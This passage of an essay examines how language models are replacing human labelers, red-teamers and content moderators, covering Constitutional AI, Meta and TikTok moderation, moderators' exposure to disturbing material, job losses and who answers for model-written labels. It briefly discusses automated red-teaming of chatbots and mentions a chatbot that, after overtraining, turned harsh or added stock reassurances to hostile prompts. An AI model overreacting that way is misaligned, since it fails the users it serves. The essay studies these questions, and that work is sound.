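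The researchers still relied on abuse that people had written. Many of the human-written prompts came from crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues had paid to make a chatbot misbehave, and the models wrote their own prompts by imitating examples. People also had to look at the results. After too much training, the chatbot became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts, so the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

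Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't properly tested or observed. They also hope that companies will no longer need "an army of human red teamers" to do unsavory work. The hope is in tension with the warning, because red-teamers observe the system as part of their job.

### Models that read the policy

Constitutional AI uses written principles to make training labels. In a newer approach that skips the labels, policy staff give a model their written rules along with a post, and the model determines whether the post breaks them. Staff change a rule by editing the text.

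In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models that work this way. The company cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still be more accurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that advantage may have shrunk. Earlier that year Anthropic had published a method closer to Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written rules to generate examples for training a classifier. The rules concerned weapons rather than abuse, and people still spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the resulting classifier.

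Social media companies are also handing moderation to language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outsourcing firms and let AI take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content". In early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, language models have replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. The company plans to replace more than 90 percent of these requests for some types of content by the end of the year.

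heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the models did not learn from written rules alone. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a commentator who describes AI moderation as "traumatising nobody". That may be true of future posts, but it leaves out the people whose decisions trained the models.

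A company that labels nothing by hand also can't tell how often its model is wrong. To measure an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point, it needs people to judge roughly 1,800 randomly chosen posts. It needs another 1,800 for every language or rule it wants to check separately.

Such checks matter because an average can hide serious problems. Meta says its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Both could be right, because a single model may make the same mistake in every similar post, while a thousand moderators who find a rule confusing will misread it in different ways.

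### Automated red-teaming

Models can also do the red-teamer's job of writing attacks. People wrote only about 6 percent of the harmful prompts used in the final training for Constitutional AI. One red-teamer found a prepared list of prompts reassuring, and model-written attacks might similarly spare red-teamers some guilt.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation should assist red-teamers rather than replace them. The paper acknowledges that automation can save money, cover more ground and protect people from secondary trauma. But some risks depend on local politics or community norms that a general set of attacks will miss, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a red-teaming exercise succeeded.

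Their main argument is a comparison with content moderation, where they say that portraying moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to automate the work instead of improving conditions and making better use of moderators' skills. The early tools then required the remaining moderators to work faster without more support. The tools could also add to the moderators' queue by wrongly flagging harmless posts, such as those on LGBTQ+ topics.

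This history is a good reason to study what happens to the people who stay. But Zhang and colleagues offer no new data, and say only that automation "potentially contributed" to harsher treatment. They also cite a 2020 paper for the view that it's unclear whether automation makes moderation more effective, but the language models Meta now uses are far better than the filters of 2020.

One proposal is to have an expert write an attack and a model produce variations on it. The expert would write fewer attacks but would still have to imagine the original ones, which may be the part that causes guilt. Full automation would be better for a red-teamer who feels guilty about inventing abuse, while this plan makes more sense for one who is proud of the work and mainly wants better support. The same proposal includes turning realistic images into artistic ones. Lee and colleagues tried something similar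 with a cartoon filter for video, and accuracy fell sharply in their main experiment.

### How much less people see

Automation can reduce the total amount of disturbing material people see while increasing the amount each moderator sees. Suppose 100 moderators each judge 1,000 posts a day, and a tenth of the posts are disturbing. If an AI system takes over 80 percent of the posts and the company keeps 20 moderators, each still judges 1,000 posts a day. Each will see more disturbing posts than before if more than a tenth of the remaining posts are disturbing.

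| | Before | AI takes 60% of the disturbing posts | AI takes 90% of the disturbing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that people judge | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Disturbing posts among them | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderators | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Disturbing posts per moderator | 100 | 200 | 50 |

Which of these happens depends on whether the AI is better at judging disturbing posts or harmless ones. An obvious beheading video is easy to classify, so moderators may be left with milder but more ambiguous posts. But Meta wants people to keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to law enforcement, and these may involve some of the worst material. Even the favorable case may not help moderators much, because seeing 50 disturbing posts a day is still daily exposure, which Spence and DeMarco linked to distress.

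No company seems to have published figures on how much its moderators' exposure to distressing content has fallen. Meta's announcement gives none. TikTok has said it uses AI to reduce how much of this content moderators see, according to Space Daily, but *Digital Services Act* (2025), TikTok's summary of its European transparency report, covers removals and accuracy, not exposure.

TikTok publishes the share of its removals that are automated. It was over 85 percent in August 2025, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that it was more than 97 percent of 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves fewer than 62,000 videos a day for people to remove, but these may still be severe. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the job included moderating child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism and self-harm.

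Removals are a poor measure of exposure because moderators also watch videos that they decide to keep. *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users* (Gatchalian, 2025) reports that in February 2025 TikTok was flagging 1.6 million videos a day and automatically removing 85 percent of them before they reached its moderators, which left 240,000. TikTok has said that about 40,000 people work on trust and safety, so the average would be six videos each per day. Even if only a tenth of those people were moderators, the average would be 60, but moderators describe judging hundreds a day. These figures must therefore leave out much of what moderators watch.

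Checking the AI's decisions adds to people's exposure to harmful content. If people reviewed just 1% of TikTok's automated removals, they would have to watch about 20,000 videos a day.

### Jobs that disappear and jobs that move

The job losses are better documented than the drop in exposure. TikTok cut about 500 jobs in Malaysia in 2024, most of them held by moderators, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). In 2025 the company put more than 400 London jobs at risk. Heer quotes a Meta employee who told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These figures cover social media staff, and it's unclear how many data labelers have lost work to automation.

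AI may not have taken all of these jobs. TikTok told British MPs its plan relied on "AI, third parties and specialist teams", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The TUC, a federation of British unions, says low-paid workers abroad will do some of the work. If so, some of the exposure to harmful content has only moved to people with less protection. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that some moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, when those in Britain earned about £2,000. The MPs complained that TikTok had not shared the data or risk assessment behind its claim that the changes would make users safer.

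Losing the job can also hurt people. In Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey, former moderators who had no other work were more distressed than those who did. A company that automates the review of its most disturbing content could avoid some of this harm by offering its moderators other work, such as checking the AI's decisions about milder content.

### Who answers for the labels

When a model does the labeling, the people who write its rules have more influence over each decision. In Constitutional AI, the model applied each of the 16 principles to about 11,400 harmlessness comparisons on average. A badly worded principle can therefore spoil thousands of labels, whereas a careless crowdworker would have spoiled only her own. Bai and colleagues say that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redo them.

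Replacing human labelers with AI models could increase the strain on policy staff, who can no longer count on hundreds of labelers to notice a bad rule. It could also make everyone involved feel less responsible. A principle based on what a wise person would say leaves most of the decision to the model, so the person who wrote the principle can blame how the model interpreted it, and the engineers can blame the principle. Nobody seems to have measured guilt or moral distress in people who write rules for models.

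Replacing labelers with a model can also hide doubts about how to label a case. The labeler in Nairobi who wasn't sure whether a story counted as sexual violence asked OpenAI's researchers. A model labeling as Bai and colleagues describe might give one answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45. Those numbers would go straight into the training data, and nobody would need to look at the story. A company could fix this cheaply by sending the comparisons with probabilities closest to 0.5 to the people who wrote the principles.

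Objections are harder to replace than labels. If a model takes over from Dina, the invented labeler, she no longer has to approve a reply she thinks is dangerous. That ends her moral distress over the labels, but the chatbot still ends the conversation with the suicidal user. The company also loses someone who might have told it that the rule was wrong. It could ask a model to argue against each rule, and today's models would probably raise many of the same objections, but someone with the power to change the rule would still have to read them.

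Meta's remaining employees may face a new version of Dina's problem. One told the Guardian they had repeatedly tried to contact teams about an issue, only to find that the teams no longer existed. Another said it was now much harder to reach anyone who could help a user with a complicated case. People who see that a decision is wrong but can't get it corrected are in the situation Jameton described, although the published accounts don't describe how much it troubled these employees. According to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta has also planned to have AI assess the privacy and social risks of its products. This would leave fewer people with the authority to object.
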